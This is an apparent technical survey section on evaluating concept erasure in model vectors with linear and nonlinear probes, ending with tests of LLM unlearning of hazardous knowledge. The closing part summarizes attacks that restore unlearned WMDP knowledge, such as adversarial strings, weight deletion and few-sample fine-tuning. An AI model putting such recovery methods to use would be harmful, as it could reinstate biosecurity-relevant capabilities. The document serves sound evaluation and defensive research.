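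An example from *LEACE* by Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) helps explain why one round of projection is not enough. Let s and z each be +1 or −1 at random, with z the attribute, and let the vector be (s, s + z). The best linear classifier subtracts the first coordinate from the second, which gives z exactly. Projecting out its weights leaves only the sum of the coordinates, 2s + z. This sum averages +1 when z is +1 and −1 when z is −1, so it still predicts the attribute. A second round removes the sum too, which erases s even though s is unrelated to z.

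Erasing an attribute can do a lot of damage to the vectors. When Belrose and colleagues used 20 rounds of INLP to erase parts of speech from the vectors of the language model BERT, they deleted 360 dimensions, and classifiers could still predict parts of speech better than by always guessing the most common one.

In *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, Ravfogel and colleagues turned erasure into a game between a probe with weights θ and a projection P that may delete at most k directions:

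min over θ, max over P, of Σ loss(yₙ, θ·Phₙ).

Training adjusts the probe's parameters θ to minimize its total loss on the labels yₙ, and the projection P to maximize that loss. For linear regression, the exact solution is to delete the one direction along which the vectors covary with the attribute. INLP instead deletes the direction of the regression weights, which is generally different, so it may need more rounds than necessary. Classification has no such formula. The paper's method, R-LACE, lets P range over weighted averages of projections, which makes the problem easier to optimize, and updates θ and P in alternating steps.

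LEACE also uses a formula for classification, instead of the minimax game that R-LACE solves. On BERT vectors of short biographies, it reduced the accuracy of linear classifiers predicting sex to chance while changing the vectors only slightly. R-LACE came close but took about 100 times as long. To remove part-of-speech information, LEACE deleted 17 dimensions.

LEACE is now the usual linear eraser, and INLP and R-LACE are mostly of historical interest. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026), for example, uses LEACE as its main method. A newer variant, SPLINCE (*Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, 2025), gives the same guarantee and also preserves the covariance between the vectors and a chosen task. For an attribute with two values, a linear model retrained without a penalty on its weights makes identical predictions from LEACE and SPLINCE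 vectors, so one linear test can cover both. Neither method protects against nonlinear probes, which need a separate test.

### When linear probes must fail

A vector linearly guards an attribute if, under every convex loss, no linear predictor of the attribute from the vector has a lower expected loss than the best constant guess. A loss is convex if the loss of an average prediction is never higher than the average loss of the individual predictions. Log loss and squared error are convex, but the share of wrong answers is not.

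Belrose and colleagues prove that linear guardedness holds exactly when every class has the same mean vector, and that this in turn holds exactly when every coordinate has zero covariance with the attribute. For an attribute coded as 0 or 1, with a share p of ones, the link between means and covariance is

Cov(h, z) = p(1 − p)(μ₁ − μ₀),

where μ₁ and μ₀ are the two class means.

To see that equal means are sufficient, take any linear predictor Wh + b and replace each of its predictions with the average prediction for that class. By convexity, this cannot raise the expected loss. Because the predictor is linear, the average prediction for a class is the prediction at the class mean. If all classes have the mean μ, that prediction is Wμ + b for everyone, so a constant guess does at least as well:

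E[loss(Wh + b, z)] ≥ E[loss(Wμ + b, z)].

For log loss and a two-valued attribute z, a linear probe can beat the best constant guess unless the two classes have equal mean vectors. The best constant guess is p, the probability that z = 1. If a probe starts from this guess and adds small weights w on the vector h, its loss changes by about −w·Cov(h, z). When the class means differ, this covariance is nonzero, and small weights in its direction lower the loss.

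The LEACE formula is

r(h) = h − Σ^(1/2) P Σ^(−1/2) (h − μ).

Here h is the original vector, r(h) the erased one, and μ the mean of all the vectors. Σ is their covariance matrix, which records how each pair of coordinates varies together. Multiplying by Σ^(−1/2) "whitens" the vectors, so that they spread equally in every direction, and multiplying by Σ^(1/2) reverses this. (If Σ has no inverse, a pseudoinverse takes its place.) P is the orthogonal projection onto the whitened directions that covary with the attribute. With two classes there is only one such direction, and the formula simplifies to

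r(h) = h − c · [c·Σ⁻¹(h − μ)] / [c·Σ⁻¹c], where c = Cov(h, z).

The fraction is a rescaled version of the best linear estimate of z. For the vector (s, s + z), c is (0, 1) and the fraction equals z, so LEACE returns (s, s). This keeps s, which INLP destroyed, with a mean squared change of 1. Setting the second coordinate to zero would also guard z, but the mean squared change would be 2.

Among erasers of this linear form, LEACE makes the smallest mean squared change that achieves guardedness. This does not ensure that every useful property survives, so evaluators should test utility separately. *Hidden not Deleted* (2026) considers two features whose directions have cosine similarity ρ. Projecting out one orthogonally leaves only 1 − ρ² of the other's squared length, or 19% when ρ is 0.9.

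### Two guarded vectors that reveal the attribute

The first example is the earlier arrangement of four clusters, written as a formula. Let u and z each be +1 or −1 at random, where z is the attribute, and let the vector be (u, zu). Both classes have mean (0, 0), so the vector linearly guards z, although the product of its coordinates always equals z.

LEACE would return these vectors unchanged because the covariance it removes is already zero. A developer could then truthfully report perfect linear erasure even though the vectors still reveal the attribute completely.

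The second example has a single coordinate. In class A it is 1 with probability 0.9 and −9 otherwise. In class B it is −1 with probability 0.9 and 9 otherwise. Both class means are zero, since 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 9 = 0, so the coordinate linearly guards the class. Yet a linear classifier that assigns positive values to A and negative values to B is right 90% of the time.

Log loss penalizes confident mistakes more heavily, whereas accuracy counts all mistakes equally. Here the mistakes occur at extreme values. Suppose a probe uses the coordinate as the log-odds of class A. Its typical prediction is correct and moderately confident, but at −9 and 9 it gives the wrong class a probability close to 1. Its average loss is about 1.71 bits, compared with 1 bit for guessing. Smaller weights reduce the penalty, but no nonzero weight beats guessing.

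The example also shows that a few extreme values can hide a difference between typical members of two classes. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) finds that a single projection along the difference in means guards the unwanted attribute about as well as 35 rounds of INLP, but cautions that the mean is sensitive to outliers. It also proposes a version based on a kind of median.

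A probe can also have a high loss, which suggests that the attribute was removed, while still predicting the attribute accurately. In their paper on log-linear guardedness, Ravfogel and colleagues describe a classifier that always gives the correct class a probability slightly above 50%. If that probability is 51%, the classifier is never wrong, but its loss is 0.97 bits. A probe with a heavy penalty on its weights can behave this way, so an evaluator should vary the penalty and report accuracy alongside loss.

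### What downstream classifiers can recover

A four-class linear classifier can reveal the attribute in the four-cluster example because picking the label with the highest score is a nonlinear step.

Ravfogel and colleagues looked for the same kind of leak in BERT vectors of biographies after using R-LACE to erase sex from them. They trained two linear classifiers together. The first sorted the biographies into a small number of arbitrary classes, and the second predicted sex from the chosen class alone. With four to eight classes, the pair recovered sex almost perfectly. The training selected classes that would leak as much as possible, so the result shows what an attacker can do with the vectors. When the researchers trained ordinary classifiers to choose between two professions, much less information leaked.

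They also prove a bound for the two-label case. Suppose men and women are equally common and no linear classifier can predict sex from the vectors with more than 51% accuracy. Then any two-label linear classifier that uses them gives each label to men and women at rates that differ by at most two percentage points. The bound applies to men and women overall, so the rates can differ more within one profession.

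Belrose and colleagues compared how often a classifier recognized the true profession of women and of men, and took the root mean square of the gap across professions. LEACE reduced this gap from 0.198 to 0.084, but the gap rose to 0.158 when they refitted the classifier to the erased vectors.

### Groups within the data

Erasure over a whole population can leave, or even create, a difference within each group. Suppose the vector has two coordinates: occupation, coded 1 for nurses and 0 for surgeons, and sex, coded 1 for women and 0 for men. Half the people are women, 80% of the women are nurses, and 20% of the men are. LEACE makes the second coordinate constant. It also subtracts 0.6 × (sex − 0.5) from the first, because the average occupation is 0.8 for women and 0.2 for men. The first coordinate then takes four values:

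| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Nurses | 0.7 | 1.3 |
| Surgeons | −0.3 | 0.3 |

Women and men both average 0.5 overall, so the vector linearly guards sex. But an attacker who also knows someone's occupation can use a linear formula to determine their sex with certainty. Before the erasure, the first coordinate revealed nothing about sex beyond what occupation did.

He and colleagues prove a general version. If an attribute is associated with a task label, and the vectors guard the attribute while the task classes still have different means, then the attribute must covary with the vectors inside at least one task class. No linear eraser, however well designed, can guard the attribute both over the population and within each task class unless it gives up the linear signal for the task.

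One test of LEACE used photographs from CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, with vectors from four image networks and 85 pairs of attributes. In each pair, one attribute was the task and the other was the property to erase. Attempts to recover the erased attribute were scored by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen member of one class scores higher than a randomly chosen member of the other, where 0.5 is chance. For vectors from the network CLIP, a linear classifier that knew the task label had an average AUROC of 0.579 within task classes, and 0.619 for the third of pairs whose attributes were most strongly associated.

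A test on chest X-rays gave similar but less certain results. The task was to detect a collapsed lung, and the attribute was whether the patient had a chest tube, which reveals past treatment. The linear attacker reached 0.606 within diagnosis groups, but each test fold had only 34 images with a tube and no collapsed lung.

The proposed eraser, TC-LEACE, equalizes the means within each task class instead of over the population. On the X-rays, attackers recovered no less within diagnosis groups after TC-LEACE than after LEACE, but TC-LEACE kept much more of the diagnostic signal. LEACE lowered the AUROC of a linear lung classifier by 0.176, and TC-LEACE lowered it by 0.042. By design, TC-LEACE leaves in the vectors whatever the diagnosis already implies about the tube, so it suits a claim that permits this inference.

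A shift in the data can expose the attribute in the same way. If a developer fits the eraser on nurses and surgeons together and later releases vectors of nurses only, the women average 0.7 and the men 1.3, so a linear probe can predict gender without extra information. Changes of language, hospital or camera could also move the class means apart in directions that the eraser does not remove.

### New samples, other positions and later layers

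An eraser computed from estimated means and covariances makes the estimated class means exactly equal on the fitting data. Even on new data from the same population, they differ slightly because the estimates contain sampling error.

He and colleagues give a rough size for the remaining difference. Measured in whitened coordinates, the squared distance between the class means is about

(d − 1) / (n p(1 − p)),

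where d is the number of dimensions, n the number of fitting examples, and p the share in one class. With 768 dimensions, 10,000 examples and equal classes, this is 0.31. If the classes are normally distributed, a probe pointing exactly along the difference would have an AUROC of 0.65. With 100,000 examples, it would be 0.55. A real probe does worse because it has to estimate the direction from its own data.

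In the CelebA experiment, a linear probe that He and colleagues trained and scored on the fitting data had an AUROC of exactly 0.5 in every case. On new people, linear attackers without the task label averaged between 0.538 and 0.554, depending on the network. (Nonlinear attackers reached 0.863 to 0.903 on the same vectors.)

Another problem arises if the developer releases a whole model with an eraser inserted at one layer, instead of only the erased vectors. A language model computes a vector for every token, or piece of text, at every layer, and later layers can combine information from many tokens. *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (2026) found that a probe for a concept still had an AUROC of 0.919 on the average of all the tokens' vectors. An eraser applied only to the last token's vector would leave the other vectors at that layer unchanged. *LLM Layers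 Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) cites several studies in which later parts of a network compensated after researchers disabled earlier ones.

Belrose and colleagues respond with concept scrubbing, which erases the attribute at every layer. They fit the first eraser, run the model with it in place to get the second layer's vectors, fit the second eraser on those, and repeat this for each later layer. They fit the erasers in order because each one changes the inputs to later layers, so later erasers fitted on the original model would not match the vectors they are applied to.

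Scrubbing part-of-speech information from the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model raised its prediction loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte. Erasing the same number of random dimensions left the loss at 0.69. This suggests that most of the damage came from losing part-of-speech information rather than from deleting dimensions. The model may still be using the attribute, however, since nonlinear traces of it may remain.

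### Fitting, attacking and scoring on separate data

The evaluator needs three sets of vectors, split by person so that nobody's vectors appear in more than one set. The first is for fitting the eraser, the second for training probes, and the third for scoring them.

The probe's training data, like its scoring data, must be separate from the data used to fit the eraser. Suppose an evaluator fits LEACE on one set, trains a probe on that set after erasure, and scores it on new people. LEACE makes the class means of the training vectors exactly equal, so the best linear probe under log loss has zero weights and ignores its input. It will score at chance on any data, even if the attribute can still be predicted from the new vectors. A probe trained on a second set can learn the small differences between classes that the eraser missed.

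1. Fit the eraser on the first set and freeze it. Check that the erased class means are equal there, which tests the code but says nothing about new data.
2. Apply the frozen eraser to the other two sets.
3. Train linear probes on the second set with several penalties on their weights, using part of that set to choose among them. Give some probes any permitted information that recipients will have, such as occupation.
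4. Score the chosen probes once on the third set. Report loss, accuracy and AUROC, both overall and within each task class.
5. Repeat the attack on the original vectors as a positive control, and with shuffled labels as a negative control. Add any planted signal after the erasure, because an eraser fitted to vectors that already contain the signal would remove it.

He and colleagues used a version of this design. In each of five rounds, they kept a fifth of the people for scoring and gave 80% of the rest to the eraser and 20% to the attacker. They also set aside a tenth of each part for choosing between models. This division favours the eraser, since a real recipient might have far more labelled vectors than their attacker did. An evaluator can check how much this matters by enlarging the attacker's share until the probe stops improving.

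If a linear probe beats chance, refitting the eraser on more data can help find the cause. When the error comes from sampling, doubling the data used to fit the eraser should roughly halve the squared distance between the class means on new data. If the distance stops shrinking, the fitting data and the new data probably come from different populations, or the developer is applying the eraser incorrectly. A leak within task classes can persist at any sample size. He and colleagues confirmed this on the X-rays by fitting LEACE to the same vectors they attacked, so that the global guarantee held exactly. A linear attacker given the diagnosis still had AUROCs of 0.564 and 0.530 in the two diagnosis groups, while TC-LEACE reduced them to 0.502 and 0.483.

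## Testing erased vectors with nonlinear classifiers

One way to keep an attribute out of vectors is to train the encoder, the network that produces them, against an adversary, a second network that learns to predict the attribute while the encoder learns to make it fail. *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data* (Elazar and Goldberg, 2018) tested whether the attribute is gone once the adversary does no better than guessing.

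Elazar and Goldberg trained encoders on tweets to predict either sentiment or whether a tweet mentioned another user. The attributes to remove were the tweet author's race, sex and age group. The race labels are a proxy that other researchers inferred from location and dialect. Each experiment used at least 160,000 training tweets, balanced so that guessing gave 50% accuracy on every label. They then froze the encoder and trained a new classifier on its vectors, using the adversary's architecture and the same tweets.

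| Task | Attribute | New classifier, encoder trained without an adversary | New classifier, encoder trained with one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Race | 64.5% | 56.0% |
| Mention | Race | 71.5% | 63.1% |
| Mention | Sex | 60.1% | 58.5% |
| Mention | Age group | 59.4% | 57.3% |

The adversary's own accuracy was between 49% and 54% in all four cases. For sex, it was near chance although the training had removed less than two of the ten points by which the vectors beat guessing. (For sentiment and race, the text gives the adversary 49.0%, while the table implies 51.0%.)

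An adversary used in training cannot serve as the test because the encoder keeps changing in response to it. Suppose the encoder stores the author's sex in one number, +1 for women and −1 for men. Once the adversary has learned this, the encoder can swap the signs, and it can swap them again each time the adversary relearns them. Averaged over training, the adversary does no better than guessing, although the number always reveals the author's sex. If the encoder is then frozen, a new classifier trained on its vectors easily learns the current signs. Real encoders change in less regular ways, but the adversary's score still measures only how well its current weights perform on vectors from an encoder trained to defeat them.

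Larger adversaries, a heavier penalty and several adversaries at once all reduced the leak, but none eliminated it. On 166,000 tweets not used in the adversarial training, accuracy at predicting race rose from 56.0% to 59.7%. This is another reason to train probes on people whose vectors the developer did not use to fit the eraser.

Successful attacks also need to be checked on new data. In a 2019 reply, *Adversarial removal of demographic attributes revisited*, Barrett, Kementchedjhieva, Elazar and colleagues found that the new classifier for mention detection generalized poorly to new tweets, even from the same domain. They suspected that it relied on correlations specific to the original sample. The sex and age labels covered only 436 users with up to 1,000 tweets each, so the classifier may have learned to recognize individual authors or their topics. The race result for sentiment is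 better supported because it held on unseen tweets.

### Word vectors that still cluster

Gonen and Goldberg's *Lipstick on a Pig* (2019) found a similar problem in word vectors that other researchers had "debiased", mainly by removing differences along a male–female direction. Words that had leaned male before debiasing still clustered together afterwards, separately from words that had leaned female. Deleting one direction barely changes a word's other similarities, so "nurse" can stay close to "receptionist".

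In *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025) applied LEACE to an existing dataset of about 22,000 word vectors, labeled male-leaning, female-leaning or neutral by each word's position along the male–female direction. A small neural network could still tell male-leaning from female-leaning words afterward with 96.3% accuracy. On BERT vectors of biographies, LEACE reduced a nonlinear probe's accuracy at predicting sex only slightly, from 99.4% to 98.6%.

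Clustering needs no labels, so it is an easy first check, but vectors without visible clusters may still reveal the attribute. Saillenfest and Lemberger also show two-dimensional plots in which the groups mix after nonlinear erasure. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, reject such plots as evidence because reducing many dimensions to two distorts distances.

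### Three current erasers

Saillenfest and Lemberger's method, LEOPARD, keeps an r-dimensional part of each vector and deletes the rest. It searches for the projection that makes the two classes' distributions most alike, as measured by the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

MMD² = average k(a, a′) + average k(b, b′) − 2 × average k(a, b).

Here a and a′ are vectors from one class, b and b′ are from the other, and k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / 2σ²) is a similarity score close to 1 for nearby vectors. If the two classes have the same distribution, vectors are on average as similar across classes as within them, and the MMD is zero.

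The MMD can detect patterns that linear probes miss. In the earlier example of four clusters, where the attribute is whether the two coordinates have the same sign, MMD² = (1 − e^(−2/σ²))². This is 0.75 for a kernel width σ of 1, but only 0.0004 for a width of 10. A kernel much wider than the pattern makes the difference hard to distinguish from sampling noise, so LEOPARD adds up kernels of five widths. A "cascaded" version applies LEACE first because approximately matching the distributions can leave a linear signal.

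Akbari and colleagues' method, Obliviator, works in rounds. In each round, it trains a small network to reduce the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), a kernel measure of dependence, between the network's output and the attribute. The training also keeps the output dependent on the original vectors and, if available, the task labels. Obliviator then solves an eigenvalue problem to find functions of the output that carry the most useful information and have no covariance with the attribute, and passes these to the next round.

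Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, use a conditional autoencoder. An encoder e compresses the vector x into a code of 512 numbers, and a decoder d tries to rebuild x from the code and the attribute c. Training minimizes

‖x − d(e(x), c)‖² + λ · HSIC(e(x), c).

Because the decoder receives the attribute separately, the code does not need to contain it. The developer releases only the code.

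For an attribute with two values, HSIC is MMD² times a constant when both use the same kernel on the vectors. All three methods therefore minimize nearly the same measure of dependence and differ mainly in what they preserve. Any of them could miss a pattern much finer or coarser than its kernel's width.

All three papers use Bias in Bios, a collection of about 400,000 online biographies labelled with sex and one of 28 professions. The table shows results on BERT vectors. Always guessing "male" gives about 54% accuracy.

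| Vectors | Accuracy for sex | Accuracy for profession |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.4% | 80.0% |
| LEOPARD, cascaded, 150 dimensions | 55.9% | 65.5% |
| Obliviator, without profession labels | about 56% | about 56% |
| Obliviator, with profession labels | about 56% | about 61% |
| Conditional autoencoder | about 56% | about 74% |

Simai and colleagues measured the results in the last three rows, using stronger probes than Saillenfest and Lemberger used for the first two. The autoencoder's results vary with the language model. After it processed vectors from LLaMA, classifiers predicted profession with about 81% accuracy but could still predict sex with about 63% accuracy.

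The papers also erase race from tweets. After erasure with LEOPARD, race could still be predicted with 57.2% accuracy on a balanced set, and sentiment accuracy fell from 75.8% to 70.2%. In the Obliviator paper's own tests, probes scored close to chance on both tweet collections after erasure. On the autoencoder's codes for mention detection, a neural probe predicted race with 52.9% accuracy and a nearest-neighbour probe with 57.3%, where guessing gives 50.1%.

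### What the guarantees assume

For suitable kernels, an MMD or HSIC of zero on the true distributions means that the vectors and the attribute are independent. The methods reduce estimates computed on samples, usually without reaching zero. Akbari and colleagues acknowledge that a theoretical guarantee for optimal nonlinear erasure is still an open problem. LEOPARD also assumes that all the information about the attribute lies in a linear subspace. If the attribute is spread more widely, the method has to delete many dimensions, as it did with the tweets.

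Simai and colleagues prove a theorem about "perfect nonlinear guardedness", assuming that each vector is an invertible function of the attribute and other content independent of it. If the decoder rebuilds every vector perfectly and the code is independent of the attribute, no other code that is independent of the attribute and a fixed function of the vector retains more information. The theorem shows that nothing useful is lost, but it assumes that the code is independent of the attribute, which is what a removal claim has to establish.

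They tested that premise with a permutation test, which compares the HSIC on new data with its values under 500 random shuffles of the labels. They ran the test on 20 separate samples of each size, with a 5% chance of a false alarm per sample. For mention detection, it rejected independence in none of the samples of 1,000 tweets, 4 of the samples of 2,000 and 13 of the samples of 5,000. The codes are therefore not independent of race, but the dependence is weak enough that the test misses it in small samples.

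### How strong were the attackers?

All three papers retrain their probes on erased vectors, so the attackers are at least semi-informed. None of the erasure tests gives the attacker the profession as side information, and apparently none trains the attacker on a separate set of people.

Saillenfest and Lemberger used the weakest probes, which were small neural networks from the software library scikit-learn trained for at most 20 iterations. They also reported the average of five runs, whereas a real attacker would use the best one.

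Akbari and colleagues trained three neural networks and seven support vector machines (SVMs), which classify a vector by its similarity to labelled examples, and reported the highest accuracy among the ten. When they tried to erase information about sex from the vectors with a single four-layer network, their neural probes scored at chance, while one SVM reached about 80% accuracy. After they compressed the vectors with Obliviator's eigenvalue step, the neural probes did about as well as the SVM. The uncompressed vectors had therefore still contained information about sex that the neural probes had failed to learn.

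This also weakens their argument that a neural probe's failure to fit even its own training data is strong evidence that the two classes overlap. A probe can also fail in this way because its training went wrong. They also run Obliviator until their probes perform close to chance, so those probes are part of the stopping rule and no longer a fully independent test.

Simai and colleagues used a neural network with five hidden layers and kept the best of three runs. However, they reported only the version of each eraser, out of five, that best balanced leakage and utility, which makes every method look somewhat better than a typical run. Their nearest-neighbour result also shows that the largest neural network is not always the strongest attacker.

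The researchers gave the attacker knowledge of the exact transformation only in a separate experiment on steering, which changes an attribute instead of erasing it. They used a method called MiMiC to alter a language model's internal vectors so that its text would be less toxic. MiMiC is an invertible formula, so the altered vectors held the same information as the originals. New probes could tell whether the original prompt was toxic with only 71.3% accuracy, and because the prompt's topic alone gives 71.4%, the removal appeared complete. After the researchers reversed the formula, the probes reached 84.9%. A good enough probe would have scored equally well without the reversal.

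### What a bound adds

Every result so far is only a lower limit on what an attacker could achieve. For an attribute with two equally common values, the best accuracy that any classifier could reach is

½ + ½ TV, where TV = ½ ∫ |p₁(h) − p₀(h)| dh.

TV is the total variation distance between the two classes' distributions p₁ and p₀. It is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. The formula holds because the best attacker always guesses the class that is more likely at the observed vector h, and so is right with probability ½ ∫ max(p₁, p₀) dh. A developer who proved that TV is at most 0.04 would know that no attacker could exceed 52% accuracy from the vector alone, however much computing power it had.

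Fano's inequality gives a similar limit in terms of information. If an attacker's error rate is e, the uncertainty left about a two-valued attribute is at most

H₂(e) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e).

If a vector carries 0.01 bits of information about a balanced binary attribute, 0.99 bits of uncertainty remain, so no classifier can predict the attribute from the vector with more than 55.9% accuracy. The limit is 51.9% for 0.001 bits and 68.4% for 0.1 bits.

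These limits apply to averages. If 1% of the vectors reveal the attribute completely and the others reveal nothing, the average leakage is only 0.01 bits and the best accuracy is 50.5%, but the people whose vectors are in that 1% have no protection. Simai and colleagues also use Fano's inequality, but they use it to limit how much useful content the code loses, so their result gives no upper limit on leakage.

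Estimating TV or mutual information directly is impractical for long vectors. For example, if an evaluator divided the space into cells by cutting each of 512 dimensions in half, and counted the vectors of each class in each cell, there would be more than 10^150 cells and nearly every vector would be alone in its cell. The two classes would appear perfectly separated, with an estimated TV of 1, even if they had identical distributions. Practical estimators avoid this by assuming that the distributions are smooth or that some limited family of functions can detect the difference, so they can miss any difference that violates the assumption.

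If the eraser outputs one of a small number of codes, an evaluator can estimate leakage by counting how often each code occurs in each class. With 100 equally common codes and 100,000 people per class, sampling error alone produces an estimated total variation distance of about 0.02. This error is small enough that the evaluator could put a useful confidence limit on the leakage.

Estimating mutual information with a neural network is itself an attack, because the network learns to predict the attribute or to distinguish real pairs of vector and attribute from shuffled ones. For a two-valued attribute, the simplest such estimate is the earlier bound H(z) − L, where L is a probe's loss. If the network trains badly, the estimate is too low, so a measurement of 0.01 bits does not justify the 55.9% limit. That limit requires proof that the true value is at most 0.01 bits.

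A low HSIC does not prove this either. Simai and colleagues show that, for a fixed kernel width, shrinking all the vectors towards zero drives the HSIC towards zero, even though the shrinking can be reversed. They rescale the vectors to prevent this, as do Akbari and colleagues. An evaluator should do the same before comparing HSIC values.

### When erasure must reduce utility

Suppose a share b₁ of women and b₀ of men are nurses, and the rest are surgeons. If the vectors are independent of sex, any classifier that uses only the vectors must label the same share r of both groups as nurses. Its error rate is then at least |r − b₁| among women and |r − b₀| among men, so

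error among women + error among men ≥ |b₁ − b₀|.

Zhao and Gordon (2022) prove such a limit in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, which Saillenfest and Lemberger cite for this trade-off. If 80% of the women and 20% of the men are nurses, the error rates for women and for men add up to at least 60%. With equal numbers of women and men, accuracy for occupation therefore cannot exceed 70%.

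A utility score can therefore show that a probe has failed. Suppose a developer reports that a probe predicts sex with 50% accuracy, while a classifier still predicts occupation with 90% accuracy and makes errors equally often for nurses and surgeons. The occupation classifier then labels 74% of women and 26% of men as nurses. Guessing "woman" when it outputs "nurse" and "man" otherwise predicts sex with 74% accuracy, so the probe must have missed a leak.

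The published LEOPARD results appear to include a milder case. With 50 dimensions left, the probe predicted sex with 54.1% accuracy, barely above the 53.5% from always guessing "male". But Saillenfest and Lemberger also trained a profession classifier on the same vectors. The absolute differences between the shares of women and men it assigned to each of the 28 professions added up to 0.29, which makes the total variation distance between the two sets of predictions half that, 0.145. If women and men were equally common, someone who saw only the predicted profession could therefore guess sex with about 57% accuracy. The profession classifier's predictions probably revealed more about sex than those of the probe trained to predict it.

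The limit applies only to the part of the task that the attribute predicts. Simai and colleagues simulated vectors containing three independent numbers, along with an attribute that depended on the first, and varied the strength of that dependence. As it grew, the erased code lost information about the first number but kept nearly everything about the other two. Their probe for the attribute performed near chance throughout.

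Akbari and colleagues varied the correlation between race and sentiment in real tweets. When the two were unrelated, erasing race until a probe scored 55% reduced sentiment accuracy only from 75.4% to 74.5%. When one race group wrote 80% of the happy tweets and 20% of the sad ones, accuracy fell from 72.4% to 57.8%. If the test tweets had the same imbalance, the inequality caps accuracy at 70%. That cap is not low enough to account for the fall to 57.8%, although the true limit for such imperfect vectors may be lower. Akbari and colleagues suggest that the skewed sample also biased their estimate of the dependence.

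A large loss of utility therefore does not prove that the erasure was thorough or that the loss was unavoidable. On the same BERT biographies, with neither method using profession labels, the autoencoder kept 18 points more profession accuracy than Obliviator at roughly the same accuracy for predicting sex. If the developer must keep more utility than the inequality allows, they can claim only that the representation leaks nothing about the attribute beyond what the task label reveals.

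### Which probes to run, and in what order

No source prescribes a standard set of attacking classifiers. The order below starts with classifiers that need little compute and rarely fail to train, and moves towards ones that need more. As in the linear test, the evaluator uses separate groups of people to fit the eraser, train the classifiers and score them. Every classifier also gets the side information that recipients will have.

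1. Run linear probes. Approximate nonlinear erasers can leave linear traces, as standard LEOPARD did.
2. Run nearest-neighbour classifiers with several numbers of neighbours, and SVMs with several kernel widths. Neither depends on a neural network's learning rate or starting weights.
3. Train neural networks with one, two and five hidden layers, each with several learning rates and at least three seeds. Continue until the loss on development data stops falling, and keep the best run instead of averaging.
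4. Compress the vectors, rescale every dimension, and repeat steps 2 and 3. This can expose information that a neural probe failed to learn from the full vectors.
5. Train classifiers for the permitted tasks and try to predict the attribute from their outputs.
6. Use the eraser's formula. If it is invertible, reverse it and attack the result. Otherwise, train a network on before-and-after pairs to reconstruct the original vectors, and apply a probe that works on originals.
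7. Give the best attacker twice as many labelled vectors, and keep doubling until its accuracy stops rising.

If the claim is that the erased vectors are independent of the attribute, the evaluator should also run a permutation test of independence on the largest available sample. Rejecting independence refutes the claim even if every probe has failed to predict the attribute, but it does not measure how accurately an attacker could predict the attribute.

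If all the probes fail, the evaluator should plant a weak nonlinear signal in the erased vectors and check which probes can detect it.

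## Testing language and image models after unlearning

Users of an unlearned language model can prompt it in any language or format, and those with its weights can also change it. A model often passes tests that need little access but fails those that need more. *Open-MMUnlearning* (2026) sorts tests by whether the evaluator changes the input, reads the model's internal vectors, uses the probabilities it gives to text, or changes the model itself.

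Many researchers measure hazardous knowledge with the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of four-option multiple-choice questions. It has 1,273 questions on biology (WMDP-Bio) and 1,987 on cybersecurity. According to *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026), an ideal unlearned model scores about 25% on these, the same as random guessing. It should also do about as well as it did before unlearning on MMLU, a test of general knowledge in 57 subjects.

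### How the main methods work

Training normally lowers the loss −log p, where p is the probability that the model gives the training text. Gradient ascent instead raises this loss on the forget set, and the loss grows without limit as p approaches zero. Toufikuzzaman, Mousavi and Lee (2026), in *BLADE*, blame the resulting very large updates for destroying the model's general ability. A common variant, gradient difference, also trains on the retain set to limit the damage.

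Negative preference optimization (NPO) treats the answers in the forget set as ones that users disliked. Its updates are those of gradient ascent multiplied by a weight

w = 2r^β / (1 + r^β),

where r is the answer's current probability divided by its probability under the original model, and β is a setting. At the start, r and w are both 1. As the answer becomes less likely, w falls towards zero and the training slows down. With β = 0.1, w is still about 0.4 when the answer has become a million times less likely, so NPO dampens the updates without stopping them.

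Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) changes activations, the vectors that a model computes at each layer. The developer picks a layer and a fixed random vector u, then trains the model to minimize

‖h(x_f) − cu‖² + α‖h(x_r) − h₀(x_r)‖².

Here h is the layer's activation in the model under training, and h₀ is its activation in the original model. The text x_f comes from the forget set and x_r from the retain set, and c and α are settings. Training pushes the activations for hazardous text towards one arbitrary vector and keeps those for other text nearly unchanged. *Beyond forgetting* (Dang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes the effect as flooding the model with noise that obscures its access to the knowledge.

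These objectives depend only on the model's outputs or on the activations at one layer, so they don't measure what the weights still store, and a small change to the weights can be enough to satisfy them. In a well-known RMU version of Zephyr-7B, a chat model with 32 layers, the developers changed only layers 5, 6 and 7. The other 29 layers kept their original weights, so whatever knowledge they held is still there.

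The choice of vector also has little effect on the WMDP score. When Dang and colleagues pushed Zephyr's activations towards a random vector, its score fell from 54.4% to 25.6%. When they instead added a direction associated with truthful answers, the score fell to 28.2%, and the model became more truthful on a separate test. A developer can therefore bring the score close to chance in different ways without locating the knowledge.

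### One set of models, seven tests

In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2024), Łucki, Wei and colleagues showed how much the choice of test matters. They tested the RMU version of Zephyr and trained an NPO version. For comparison, they also trained a version with direct preference optimization (DPO), a standard way of teaching models to refuse. The original Zephyr model scored 64.4% on WMDP-Bio.

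| Test | RMU | NPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary questions | 29.9% | 29.5% | 27.9% |
| Reading answers from activations | 31.8% | 38.6% | 48.2% |
| Removing a direction from activations | 64.7% | 45.1% | 50.7% |
| Adding a searched string to each question | 53.9% | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Deleting selected weights | 54.0% | 40.4% | 50.4% |
| Training on 5 forget-set samples | 62.4% | 47.4% | 57.3% |
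| Training on 10 retain-set samples | 61.6% | 52.7% | 57.0% |

The five samples behind the 62.4% came from the forget set, although Feng and colleagues describe them as retain-set data. This makes little difference to the conclusion about RMU, because ten retain-set samples had almost the same effect.

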